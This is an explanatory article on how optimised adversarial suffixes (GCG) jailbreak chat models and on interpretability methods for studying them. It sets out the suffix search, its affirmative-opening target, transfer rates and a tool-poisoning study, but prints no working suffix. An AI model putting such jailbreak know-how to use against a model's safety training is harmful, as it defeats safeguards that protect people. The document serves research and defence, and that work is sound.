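# What adversarial suffixes do inside a language model, and how far interpretability tools can read it

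## What is an optimised suffix, and which activations can it change?

Developers train chat models to refuse certain requests, such as for help forging a passport. An optimised suffix is a short string of text that makes such a model comply. A computer program finds the string by trying candidates and measuring their effect, and the attacker pastes it after the plainly worded request. Most of these strings are a jumble of word fragments, punctuation and stray words that makes no sense to a human reader.

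An optimised suffix is a kind of adversarial example, an input altered to make a machine-learning system fail. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the standard way to find such a suffix for a chat model. The text of a handwritten jailbreak, such as a role-play or a plea, at least hints at why it might work. Because a GCG string gives no such hint, researchers have looked for the explanation in the numbers that the model computes between prompt and reply.

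### From tokens to a reply

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The models discussed here are transformers, which pass these vectors through a stack of layers and hold one vector for each token position at every layer. That vector is the activation, or hidden state, at that position and layer. Each layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it, so each position carries a running sum across the layers, called the residual stream.

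Two components do the adding. Attention brings in information from other positions: it computes a weight for each position that it may draw on, then sums transformed copies of the vectors there in proportion to the weights. Several attention heads do this side by side in each layer, each with its own weights. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time and has no access to the rest. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write a layer as

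$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big)$$

where $x_i^{(l)}$ is the activation at position $i$ on entry to layer $l$, and $x_{1:i}^{(l)}$ stands for the activations at positions 1 to $i$. After the top layer the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

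Before a chat model reads a user's message, software wraps it in a chat template, a set of fixed tokens that mark who is speaking. The template tokens that matter here come between the user's message and the model's reply, so the full order is request, suffix, template tokens, reply. *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (2024) uses a very simple template in which the prompt always ends with the word "Response" and a colon. The model predicts the first word of its reply from the final template token, which is the last position in the prompt. Because that token is the same in every prompt, researchers can compare activations at the last position across thousands of different requests.

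### How the search finds a string

GCG needs a number to push down. One could take a complete harmful answer as the target and measure how improbable the model finds it, but Zou and colleagues rejected this, because a request has many possible answers and because such a target would suit only one request. They chose an affirmative opening, "Sure, here is", followed by a restatement of the request. For a request $r$, a suffix $s$ and a target opening $y$, the loss is

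$$\mathcal{L}(s) = -\log p(y \mid r, s) = -\sum_k \log p(y_k \mid r, s, y_{<k})$$

so a lower loss means a more probable opening. The restatement has a purpose. If the target were only "Sure", a string that told the model to forget the request and tell a joke would do just as well.

An opening can be enough because the model conditions each new word on the words already there. In the experiments of Zou and colleagues, a reply that began by agreeing usually went on to give the requested content. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) explains this by citing earlier work by Qi and colleagues, which found that the output probabilities of a safety-trained model differ from those of a model without safety training mainly over the first few tokens of the reply.

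Searching for a suffix is harder than searching for an adversarial image, because an attacker can change a pixel's value slightly but has to replace a token with a different one. Testing every possible swap at every position in the suffix would take far too much computation. GCG instead computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the choice of token at each position, which gives a rough estimate of which swaps would help. Because the estimate is only a linear approximation, GCG uses it to make a shortlist, then runs the model on a sample of the shortlisted swaps, keeps the one with the lowest measured loss and repeats the process. To find a suffix that works on many requests, it adds up the losses over a set of requests. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) had already used gradient-guided swaps to find short strings that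 pushed classifiers, question-answering systems and the early language model GPT-2 towards a chosen kind of output on almost any input.

GCG selects suffixes by the model's output probabilities alone. Its loss has no term for grammar or sense, which is why the suffixes come out as gibberish. It also has no term for the model's internal state, so two suffixes could in principle reach the same loss through different internal computations.

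### The activations that an appended string cannot reach

In the attention term above, the subscript $1{:}i$ means that position $i$ attends only to positions 1 to $i$. A causal mask enforces this by setting the attention weight on every later position to zero.

A short proof by induction follows. On entry to the first layer, the activation at a position is the embedding of its own token, and no other token influences it. Suppose that at some layer the activation at each position depends only on the tokens up to and including that position. The layer computes its output at position $i$ from the activations at positions 1 to $i$, so this output also depends only on tokens 1 to $i$. The same step carries the property up through every layer. If the request ends at position $m$, then for every layer $l$ and every position $i \le m$

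$$x_i^{(l)}(\text{request} + \text{suffix}) = x_i^{(l)}(\text{request}).$$

The equality is exact apart from rounding error, and it holds for any suffix, however it was produced. It also holds while the model writes its reply, because the reply comes after the suffix.

Take a prompt of eight tokens, with whole words standing in for tokens. (Real prompts also open with a few template tokens, which lie before the request and which the suffix cannot affect.)

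| Position | Token | Part | Depends on tokens | Can the suffix change the activation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Forge" | request | 1 | no |
| 2 | "a" | request | 1–2 | no |
| 3 | "passport" | request | 1–3 | no |
| 4 | first suffix token | suffix | 1–4 | yes |
| 5 | second suffix token | suffix | 1–5 | yes |
| 6 | marker that ends the user's turn | template | 1–6 | yes |
| 7 | marker that opens the reply | template (last position) | 1–7 | yes |
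| 8 | first word of the reply | reply | 1–8 | yes |

Without the suffix, the two template tokens would be at positions 4 and 5, so a comparison of the two runs has to match tokens by role rather than position. The three request tokens have identical activations in both runs at every layer. The template tokens have the same text in both runs, so any difference in their activations comes either from these particular suffix tokens or from the presence of two extra tokens. To distinguish these causes, Arditi and colleagues ran each request a third time with a random string of the same length as the suffix.

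The arithmetic at position 7 shows what a suffix can do. In one attention head, the output there is a weighted sum

$$a_1 v_1 + a_2 v_2 + \dots + a_7 v_7$$

in which $v_j$ is a transformed copy of the activation at position $j$ and the weights are positive and add up to one. The suffix leaves $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$ untouched in every layer. Whatever the model has computed about the forged passport at those positions is still there for later positions to draw on. The weights, though, can change. The suffix positions now take a share of a fixed total, and the activation at position 7, which helps to set the weights, may itself have changed in lower layers. The suffix also contributes content of its own through $v_4$ and $v_5$, and some of its influence arrives indirectly through $v_6$.

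The suffix can affect later positions only through attention, which is the only component that moves information between positions, as Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) stress in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*. The MLP at position 7 can transform the information already there but cannot bring in information from other positions. The suffix tokens come after the request and attend to it, so the activations at positions 4 and 5 mix information from both, and the same suffix produces different activations after different requests.

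A suffix therefore cannot make the words of the request look harmless to the model. A jailbreak that rewrites the request as a scene from a novel can, because it changes the tokens. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which examines both types of attack, notes that adding a suffix leaves the harmful instruction before it unchanged. A detector that read only the request positions would return the same result with or without the suffix. Similarly, the suffix can change activations along the refusal direction, a direction in activation space that researchers can use to switch refusal on or off, only from the suffix onwards.

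Unlike a suffix, a string placed before the request can change the activations of every request token, because they all come after it. *Beyond Suffixes* (Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan, 2026) reports working prefixes found with the same kind of search, so an account that is correct for suffixes may not cover every string that GCG can produce.

An adversarial string's distance from the point where the model gives its answer can also matter. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) tested a film-review classifier that is built on the small language model Pythia-1.4B and takes its verdict from the final activation. GCG strings succeeded in 97% of cases at the end of the review, 58% when placed nine tenths of the way through, and 26% at the front. According to the paper, this is because an earlier string can affect the final activation only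 through attention. In a chat model, a suffix can also affect the final activation only through attention, because template tokens separate it from the reply. Eddoubi and colleagues found no consistent advantage for either end of the prompt across five chat models.

Some models process text in both directions. One of the models that Wallace and colleagues attacked, a sentiment classifier, combines a left-to-right pass with a right-to-left one. In such a model, a string at either end of the input can change the activation at every position, so the proof above fails at its first step from one layer to the next. Most research on suffixes tests chat models in the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, which process text only from left to right.

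### Why one suffix works and another fails

Universality is the share of different requests on which one suffix works. Transfer is success on a model other than the one the search used. Zou and colleagues reported both. They optimised one suffix for Vicuna-7B and another for Llama-2-7B-Chat, both open models with seven billion parameters, using 25 requests for each suffix. On 100 new requests, the first suffix worked on Vicuna 98% of the time and the second worked on Llama-2 84% of the time. They also tried several suffixes on commercial models and counted a request as a success if any of them worked. By that measure, they succeeded on 86.6% of 388 requests with GPT-3.5 but only 2.1% with Claude 2. These results are from 2023 models and are little evidence about later ones. A year later, Arditi and colleagues called the transfer of such prompts from open to closed models unclear.

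Later measurements on open models vary much more. Ben-Tov and colleagues made about 1,200 suffixes for Gemma2-2B, a small model from Google, each for a single request, and tried them on 741 requests. Most worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest on 20 to 60%. This variation is puzzling because each suffix was optimised only for its own request. Results also differed between models. In a smaller comparison by the same researchers, single-request suffixes worked on an average of 35% of requests on Qwen2.5-1.5B, 11% on Gemma2-2B and 2% on Llama-3.1-8B.

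Suffixes can transfer from one model to another without transferring in the other direction. Eddoubi and colleagues counted a string as successful if it worked before or after the request. By that count, suffixes from Llama-2 succeeded on 73% of requests with Vicuna, 59% with Mistral and 5% with Qwen2.5, while suffixes from the other four models succeeded on none with Llama-2. A mechanism that researchers find in one model may therefore apply only to that pairing of suffix and model. The sparse-autoencoder paper reports that GCG was ineffective on both of its models, one Gemma and one Llama, so it uses suffixes from another collection, which contain readable words such as "satirical". Its results may not apply to suffixes that are pure gibberish.

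Part of the variation arises because a low loss does not guarantee that the model will comply. Liao and Sun (2024), in *AmpleGCG*, examined why some low-loss suffixes still fail on Llama-2-7B-Chat, and found that the loss on the first target token had stayed high. In an invented example, the target has ten tokens, the first of which is "Sure". Suffix A gives "Sure" a probability of 0.2 and each of the other tokens 0.99, for a total loss of about 1.7. Suffix B gives all ten a probability of 0.8, for a loss of about 2.2. A has the lower loss, so the search ranks it higher. But with A the model may well open with "Sorry" instead. The high probabilities for the other nine tokens apply only after "Sure", and once a refusal has begun, the following words tend to continue it.

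A suffix can also meet its target without the attack succeeding. Ben-Tov and colleagues recorded replies that begin with "Sure" and then refuse. When they wrote an affirmative opening into the reply themselves, many suffixes still raised the success rate more than a meaningless filler string did, so those suffixes do more than supply the first few words.

### How researchers judge success, and what the choice does to internal comparisons

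Zou and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the model made a "reasonable attempt" at the harmful task, which sometimes took human judgement. Researchers need an automatic method to judge thousands of replies, and the simplest is to check each reply against a list of phrases. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) lists 29, including "I'm sorry", "I cannot", "illegal" and "As an", and counts an attack as successful if the reply contains none of them.

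A list of refusal phrases can miscount both successes and refusals. A reply that opens with "Sure" and then turns into nonsense counts as a success. Full instructions that end with a remark that the act is illegal count as a refusal, and so would a harmful answer that happened to contain "As an example". Arditi and colleagues therefore reported two scores, one from refusal phrases and one from Llama Guard 2, a model that Meta trained to recognise harmful content. Liao and Sun required a phrase list and a harmfulness model to agree. Eddoubi and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge. Ben-Tov and colleagues used the classifier from StrongREJECT, a jailbreak benchmark, which grades replies from 0 to 1. They counted grades of 0.65 and above as successes, 0.35 and below as failures, and anything in between as borderline. Because these studies measured success differently, their percentages are not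 comparable.

The judge matters even more in studies of a model's internals, because many such studies begin by sorting runs into successes and failures. Suppose a researcher averages the activations at the last position over each group and subtracts one average from the other. If the researcher sorted the runs with a phrase list, the "successful" group contains nonsense as well as compliance, and the difference may reflect only the absence of an apology. The comparison is also somewhat circular. The model computes the first word of its reply from the last position, and a phrase list mostly matches the openings of replies, so a clean separation at that position is almost guaranteed and is weak evidence about harm.

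A harmfulness classifier has a different weakness. Small models often try to answer a technical request and get it wrong. The classifier gives the useless answer a low grade, so the run counts as a failure even though the model never refused. A probe (a small classifier that predicts a property from activations) trained on such labels could learn to tell hard topics from easy ones. Runs with nearly identical activations can also get opposite labels, because both Arditi and colleagues and Ben-Tov and colleagues had the model always choose its most probable next word. A slight difference in probability can switch that word from "Sorry" to "Sure".

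For part of their analysis, Ben-Tov and colleagues separated failures in which the reply began by agreeing from all other failures. Researchers can use this split to check whether an internal change accompanies the affirmative opening or the harmful answer.

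## Which methods can test what a suffix does inside the model?

Adding a suffix changes the activations at every position from the suffix onwards, and many of these changes may not affect the reply. Researchers have several tools for sorting these changes, and each supports a different claim. A probe can show that an activation contains a piece of information. Attribution can show which tokens the information came from. To show that the reply depends on that information, a researcher has to change the activation and see whether the reply changes.

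### What an activation contains

To build a probe, a researcher records the activation $x$ at a chosen layer and position in many runs and labels each run, for example 1 if the model complied and 0 if it refused. The researcher then fits a weight vector $w$ and an offset $b$ so that

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

comes close to the label, and measures accuracy on runs that played no part in the fitting. High accuracy means that a weighted sum of the activation's numbers is enough to predict the label.

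Difference in means needs no fitting. The researcher averages the activations in two groups of runs and subtracts:

$$r = \bar{x}_A - \bar{x}_B$$

The projection $x \cdot r / \lVert r \rVert$ then measures how far any activation $x$ lies along $r$. If group A contains harmful requests and group B contains harmless ones, $r$ is the refusal direction. Activations tend to grow longer from layer to layer, which makes raw values from different layers hard to compare. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026), a study of how training methods shape refusal, therefore divides $r$ at each layer by the average length of the activations there.

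Neither method can show whether the model uses the information. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a toy network that takes a number $x$, computes three hidden values $h = (x, 0, x)$ and outputs $y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3$, which equals $x$. A probe on $h_1$ would recover $x$ perfectly, even though $h_1$ has no influence on the output.

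With suffixes, a probe may also detect the wrong thing. If every successful run contains a GCG string and every failed run is a bare request, a probe can reach 100% accuracy by detecting gibberish. Putting suffixes in both groups helps, but if the researcher then splits the runs at random, the same suffix will appear in both the training and the test set, and the probe can score well by recognising the string. The suffixes in the test set, and preferably the requests too, should be absent from the training set.

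### Where a signal comes from

An attention head computes a weighted sum $\sum_j a_j v_j$ at the last position. The weights $a_j$ are easy to extract and plot, but they are incomplete evidence of which tokens matter, because $a_j$ measures only the share of attention that position $j$ receives, not the content $v_j$.

Direct attribution takes both into account. For a direction of interest $u$, the contribution of position $j$ through one head is

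$$c_j = a_j \,(v_j \cdot u).$$

If $u$ is the refusal direction, $c_j$ is the amount that position $j$ adds along it. $u$ can also be the direction that separates the logits of two possible first words, such as "Sorry" and "Sure". A logit is the raw value the model computes for each candidate token before converting these values to probabilities. Because the residual stream is a running sum, the contributions of all heads and MLPs and the original embedding add up to the final value along $u$. For logits, this holds only if we treat the rescaling just before the output as a constant.

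A token with a larger attention weight can contribute less to a head's output along $u$. Suppose a head gives a suffix token a weight of 0.6 and a request token a weight of 0.1, while $v_j \cdot u$ is 0.1 for the suffix token and 2 for the request token. The suffix token contributes 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. The request token contributes 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, more than three times as much with a sixth of the weight.

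*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, traces the dispute over whether attention weights explain anything to two papers from 2019. Jain and Wallace argued that attention is not an explanation, since they could often find very different weights that gave the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that the weights could still be informative, because the alternatives were constructed for single examples and a trained model might not produce them. For suffixes, a plot of attention weights is a reasonable place to start, but a claim about influence needs at least the content term as well.

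Direct attribution counts only what a component writes directly into the direction $u$. If a head in layer 10 changes where a head in layer 20 attends, it assigns the resulting effect on $u$ entirely to the head in layer 20. It also describes only a single run, so it doesn't show what the model would have done without a given component's contribution.

### What the reply depends on

Attention knockout blocks the flow of information from chosen tokens to other chosen tokens. A head computes a score $s_{ij}$ for each position $j$ that position $i$ may attend to and turns the scores into weights:

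$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}$$

To cut the link, the researcher sets $s_{ij}$ to minus infinity, which makes the weight zero. The remaining weights must still add up to one, so they grow. If the request had a weight of 0.2, the suffix 0.5 and the template tokens 0.3, blocking the suffix raises the request to 0.4 and the template tokens to 0.6. If the model then refuses again, the suffix's content may have been essential, or the request may have regained the attention it had lost. Zeroing the suffix's weight after normalization, which leaves the other weights unchanged, helps distinguish these explanations.

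The result also depends on which links the researcher blocks. If only the link from the suffix to the last position is blocked, the suffix can still act through the other template tokens. Blocking the links from the suffix to every template token in all layers removes the suffix's effect on the first word of the reply, except for the effect of shifting the template tokens' positions. Because that outcome is certain in advance, a knockout is informative only if it leaves some layers, heads or links unblocked.

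Ablation removes what a component contributes. One version replaces its output with zeros and another with its average over many prompts. To ablate only a direction, the researcher subtracts the activation's component along it:

$$x' = x - (x \cdot \hat{r})\,\hat{r}, \qquad \hat{r} = r / \lVert r \rVert$$

Ablating a component removes all the information it carried, whether relevant or not. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of the prompt "The Colosseum is in". The activations encode that the text is in English, concerns a landmark, and is a statement about location, and losing any of this information could make the answer wrong. If the researcher instead copies in activations from "The Louvre is in", only the landmark changes.

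Copying activations between runs in this way is activation patching. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs. For a suffix study these would be:

1. Run the request with a suffix that succeeds, and store the activations.
2. Run the same request with a suffix of the same length that fails, and record the output.
3. Repeat the second run, but overwrite one activation with the stored one, and see how far the output moves towards that of the first run.

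Some researchers create the second prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of key tokens. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping in similar tokens instead, keeping the number of tokens the same. When they tested both methods on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, the peak effect was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped tokens. In another task, the model has to finish a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with the name that appears only once. Certain attention heads in the smallest GPT-2 copy the name they attend to, and on normal prompts they gave the correct name an average of 0.58 of their attention. Noise disrupted this mechanism, which the experiment was supposed to locate, and the heads gave 0.26 of their attention to one name and 0.21 to the other.

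Two patches have known results, so they are good checks on the code. Patching the request positions must have no effect, because the suffix cannot change them. Patching every suffix and template position in a single layer must transfer the whole effect, because the output has no other source of difference. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove the general version of the second result for two prompts of equal length. They also prove full transfer for the last position after the last layer, from which the model computes its next token directly. A figure of 100% at either site is therefore guaranteed.

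### A worked example, and why its two halves disagree

The refusal score $S$ is the logit of a typical first word of a refusal minus that of a typical first word of a compliant answer. In an invented example, $S$ is +4 in the failed run, so the refusing word is about 55 times as probable as the complying one ($e^4 \approx 55$). In the successful run, $S$ is −2, so the complying word is about seven times as probable as the refusing one. The scores for the two suffixes differ by 6 points.

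The researcher copies one activation, say at the last position in a middle layer, from the successful run into the failed run. The score falls from +4 to −0.5. The share of the effect transferred is

$$\frac{4 - (-0.5)}{4 - (-2)} = \frac{4.5}{6} = 75\%.$$

Next comes the reverse patch, from the failed run into the successful one. The score rises from −2 to only −0.2:

$$\frac{-0.2 - (-2)}{6} = \frac{1.8}{6} = 30\%.$$

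The forward patch makes the complying word the more probable of the two. After the reverse patch, the value of −0.2 still favours compliance. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the forward patch as a test of whether an activation is sufficient to produce a behaviour, and the reverse patch as a test of whether it is necessary to maintain it. In this example, the activation is close to sufficient but far from necessary.

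A second route to the same result would explain this. Suppose the activation, A, can lower the score by 4.5 on its own, another component, B, can lower it by 4.2, and the total reduction cannot exceed 6. With $a$ and $b$ equal to 1 if the component has its value from the successful run and 0 otherwise,

$$S = 4 - \min(6,\; 4.5a + 4.2b).$$

Adding A alone gives a score of −0.5, and adding both A and B gives −2. Removing A from the successful run leaves B, which gives −0.2. Heimersheim and Nanda compare such a circuit to an OR gate, where either input is enough. In an AND gate, by contrast, adding one input to the failed run has no effect, and removing one from the successful run breaks the behaviour. A researcher who ran only the forward patch would therefore miss both inputs.

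Redundancy can also appear only after an intervention. When researchers disable an attention head, another head that was doing little may take over part of its function. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which this backup compensated for about 70% of what was lost. A low figure in the reverse direction may therefore understate what the component does in a normal run.

A high forward figure doesn't show where the change began, because an activation in layer 20 already includes the results of layers 1 to 19. If patching that activation makes the model comply, layer 20 may only be passing on a change made much earlier. Repeating the patch layer by layer, and then head by head, narrows down the source.

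The example uses logits because probabilities can hide components that work against the suffix. If the complying word has a probability of 0.001 in the failed run, no patch can lower it by more than 0.001, so such a component would go unnoticed. Zhang and Nanda clearly detected a head that lowers the probability of the correct name when they measured logit differences, but not when they measured probabilities.

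### Estimating many patches at once

Patching each attention head separately in a model with 32 layers of 32 heads takes 1,024 runs for every pair of prompts. Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate. Let $a$ be an activation in the run that receives the patch, and $\delta$ the difference between the stored value and $a$. The exact effect and its estimate are

$$\Delta = S(a + \delta) - S(a) \;\approx\; \nabla_a S \cdot \delta.$$

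The gradient $\nabla_a S$ is the rate at which the score changes with each number in $a$. Multiplying by $\delta$ assumes that this rate stays constant all the way to the patched value. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) describes this as a first-order Taylor expansion, whose error comes from the curvature it omits. One backward pass computes the gradient for every component, so a pair of prompts needs two forward passes and one backward pass in total.

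*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared the estimates from attribution patching with the results of exact patching. The correlation was weak ($R^2 = 0.27$), and the estimated effects were about twice as large as the actual ones. According to *AtP* (2024), attribution patching also misses important components when positive and negative effects cancel, or when attention is saturated, meaning that nearly all the weight is already in one place.

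Saturation matters in a suffix study because an attention head may well put almost all its weight on the suffix. If a head splits its attention between the suffix and everything else with a score difference of 5, the suffix has a weight of 0.993, and the slope at that point is only about 0.0066. If a patch then lowers the difference by 10, a linear estimate from that slope gives a change in weight of −0.066. The true change is −0.987, which leaves the suffix with almost no weight.

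Researchers use the estimate to shortlist components for exact patching. Nguyen and colleagues first patch whole layers, then run attribution patching on the components of the layers that matter most, and then patch the MLPs and the top five attention heads exactly. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) gives a reason to expect this to work. In GPT-2, four components produced 80% of the estimation error, so a few exact runs can remove most of it. However, Nguyen and colleagues patched between harmful and harmless requests, so their results locate the differences between those requests. Researchers would have to keep the request the same to locate the effect of a suffix.

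### Patches along a single direction

A researcher may want to transfer only one direction of an activation, such as the refusal direction, and leave the rest alone. With $\hat{r}$ as a vector of length one, the patched activation is

$$x' = x + \big(\hat{r} \cdot x_{\text{stored}} - \hat{r} \cdot x\big)\,\hat{r}.$$

Patching along a direction can change the reply as expected even when the model doesn't normally use that direction. A toy network from Makelov and colleagues shows how. For an input $x$, its hidden values $(h_1, h_2, h_3)$ are $(x, 0, x)$ and its output is $2h_2 + h_3$, so the input normally affects the output only through $h_3$. Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ changes the hidden values from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$. The output becomes $2 \cdot 2 + 1 = 5$, the same as for an input of 5, although $h_3$ hasn't changed.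 This happens because the direction combines $h_1$ and $h_2$, so the difference in $h_1$ between the two inputs changes $h_2$, which affects the output but is normally always 0.

Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small on the task with the two names. They trained a direction in one MLP layer to switch the model's answer, and patching it removed 46.7% of the logit gap between the names. Patching the entire MLP activation, which contains that direction, widened the gap by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that cannot reach the output, patching the rest removed only 13.5% of the gap. They consider the residual stream less prone to this illusion than the inside of an MLP. Patching a trained direction in the residual stream removed 140.7% of the gap, and still removed 127.5% after the same test.

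The whole residual stream, however, scored only 123.6%, so even this direction had a larger effect than the state that contains it. Tanyel and Ayvaz explain that the effects of perpendicular parts of an activation roughly add up to the effect of the whole, so a part can exceed the whole only if the rest has an opposing effect. A training goal that rewards a larger effect selects such parts. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed the goal to matching a target effect, most of the excess disappeared. They also note that Wu and colleagues dispute the interpretation by Makelov and colleagues. A difference-in-means direction avoids this selection because subtracting the means doesn't take the effect on the output into account. However researchers obtain a direction, they can also patch the whole activation at the same place and report both figures.

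A patch can also produce an activation that no real prompt would produce. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) compared natural activations with altered ones for three common methods, including patches along a mean difference, and found that all three moved activations outside the natural range. This is harmless if later layers ignore the change, but misleading if the change activates a pathway that ordinary inputs do not, because the model may then behave as the hypothesis predicts for the wrong reason. Even patching a whole activation at one position can cause this problem, because it combines a last-position activation from one suffix with suffix-position activations from another, which never occurs in an unpatched run.

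### Named parts: sparse autoencoders

Probes and patches test properties that a researcher has thought of in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) proposes candidates. It is a small network, trained separately from the language model, that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large dictionary:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_k f_k d_k$$

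Each $d_k$ is the direction of one feature and $f_k$ its strength, which the ReLU function keeps from going below zero. A standard version trains the network to minimise

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_k f_k,$$

where the first term penalises an inaccurate copy and the second penalises the use of many features at once. A person or another language model then reads the passages in which a feature is strongest and writes a description, such as "apologies" or "legal warnings".

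To study a suffix, the researcher computes the feature activations $f$ at the same position with and without it and lists the features that change most. With tens of thousands of features, a few will differ by chance, so it makes sense to build the list from one set of suffixes and check it on another. To test whether feature $k$ matters, the researcher subtracts its contribution, $f_k d_k$, from the original activation. Replacing the activation with the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{x}$ would also discard whatever the SAE failed to capture, and Grant and colleagues found reconstructions, among other altered activations, outside the natural range.

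The feature descriptions come from mostly readable text, so a feature labelled "apologies" may not mean the same thing when it is active on a string of word fragments. The SAE may also reconstruct such strings poorly, leaving part of the suffix's effect in the reconstruction error, which no feature describes. Barez and colleagues list more general failures, such as concepts that split across several features and features that depend on the random starting point of the SAE's training.

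### The controls a suffix study needs

Adding a successful suffix to a request that the model refuses changes at least four things: the prompt is longer, part of it is unreadable, a search has chosen some of its tokens, and the model complies. Comparison runs can introduce these changes one at a time. The table uses invented numbers for one request to show projections onto the refusal direction at the last position.

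| Run | Projection | Rival explanation that the run helps to exclude |
|---|---|---|
| request alone | 10 | |
| with fluent text of equal length | 9 | any text after the request has this effect |
| with a random suffix of equal length | 7 | any gibberish has this effect |
| with an optimised suffix that failed | 6 | any product of the search has this effect |
| with an optimised suffix that succeeded | 2 | |

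The simple comparison gives a drop of 8. A drop of 1 comes with the extra length, 2 with unreadability and 1 with the search, so only the remaining 4 is the difference between successful and failed suffixes. Without the controls, a researcher would have attributed all 8 to the attack's mechanism.

"Equal length" has to mean the same number of tokens, since strings with the same number of characters can have different numbers of tokens. The fluent text should be neutral, because a sentence that asks for help could itself affect refusal. The best failed suffix is one that reached a loss similar to the successful suffix's, because a string from the first few steps of a search is little better than a random one as a control.

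Comparing a successful and a failed suffix on the same request also controls for topic. Models refuse some requests only narrowly, and a large collection of successes will contain more of these requests than a collection of failures. The difference between the two averages would therefore partly measure topic. Testing one suffix on two requests, one where it works and one where it fails, keeps the string fixed but lets the topic vary.

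Finally, a study needs many suffixes from independent searches. Testing one suffix on a thousand requests only measures the effects of that one string. If the string happens to contain a token related to fiction, for example, the study may find a "fiction" feature and mistake it for how suffixes work in general. The uncertainty in the results depends on the number of suffixes as well as the number of requests, so adding requests can't make up for testing only one suffix.

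These comparisons show only which changes accompany success. By the last position, the model's first word is nearly determined, so some of the remaining 4 points may result from the switch to compliance. Patching between the successful and failed runs can test this.

### When a probe and a patch seem to disagree

A study of another attack, tool poisoning, shows that interpretability methods can mislead. In tool poisoning, an attacker hides an instruction in the text description of a software tool that a language model agent can call. Syed and Yasaei (2026), in *Same Payload, Different Channel*, compared how models respond to the same malicious instruction in a tool description and in the user's message. They conclude that the model represents the danger in a way that linear probes miss and activation patching recovers.

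Researchers wrote four prompts for each of 50 cases by placing a malicious instruction, and a harmless one of matching length, in each of the two channels. They trained probes to tell malicious from harmless prompts using activations at the last position in four of Llama 3.3 70B's 80 layers. They also copied activations from malicious prompts into harmless ones, and vice versa, and scored whether the output moved towards that of the prompt the activations came from.

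| Layer | Probe, user message | Probe, tool description | Trained on messages, tested on tools | Trained on tools, tested on messages | Patch, malicious into harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.75 | −0.090 |
| 32 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.80 | +0.026 |
| 48 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.59 | 0.60 | +0.095 |
| 64 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.55 | +0.095 |

Probes tested on the same channel they were trained on were right in 87 to 99% of cases. They fell to chance (0.50) only when trained on one channel and tested on the other. The patch copied the entire activation, including any part that a linear probe can read, so its success is not evidence that the representation is non-linear. The transfer test checked whether the channels share one direction, while the patch tested whether the state at the last position influences the next word.

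The patch scores need care too. With $p$, $p_m$ and $p_h$ as the next-token probabilities in the patched, malicious and harmless runs, the score is

$$\cos(p, p_m) - \cos(p, p_h).$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for identical distributions. If the patch does nothing, $p$ equals $p_h$ and the score is $\cos(p_h, p_m) - 1$, which is negative. If it transfers everything, the score is the same size but positive. Patches at later layers reach +0.095, so the −0.090 at layer 16 is about what a patch with no effect would produce. Syed and Yasaei read it as a sign that later layers treat the transplanted state as an anomaly, but that explanation isn't needed to account for the score. The scores are small because the malicious and harmless prompts produced the same first token in 44 of the 50 cases. In the other six, the patch at layers 48 and 64 switched five to the malicious prompt's token, and the reverse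 patch switched all six the other way.

For a second model, GPT-OSS 120B, patching restored 8% of the effect at the first layer and 100% at the last, with no variation between cases. Tanyel and Ayvaz's proof shows that the figure for the last layer had to be 100%. The rise before it helps show when the information behind the effect reaches the last position. That information need not concern safety, because any difference between two prompts that affects the next word must eventually reach that position.

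Syed and Yasaei report in a footnote that they first made the harmless prompts by deleting the malicious instruction. Their probes then scored a perfect 1.000 because the harmless prompts were shorter. Comparing bare and suffixed requests risks the same mistake, because a suffix makes the request longer.

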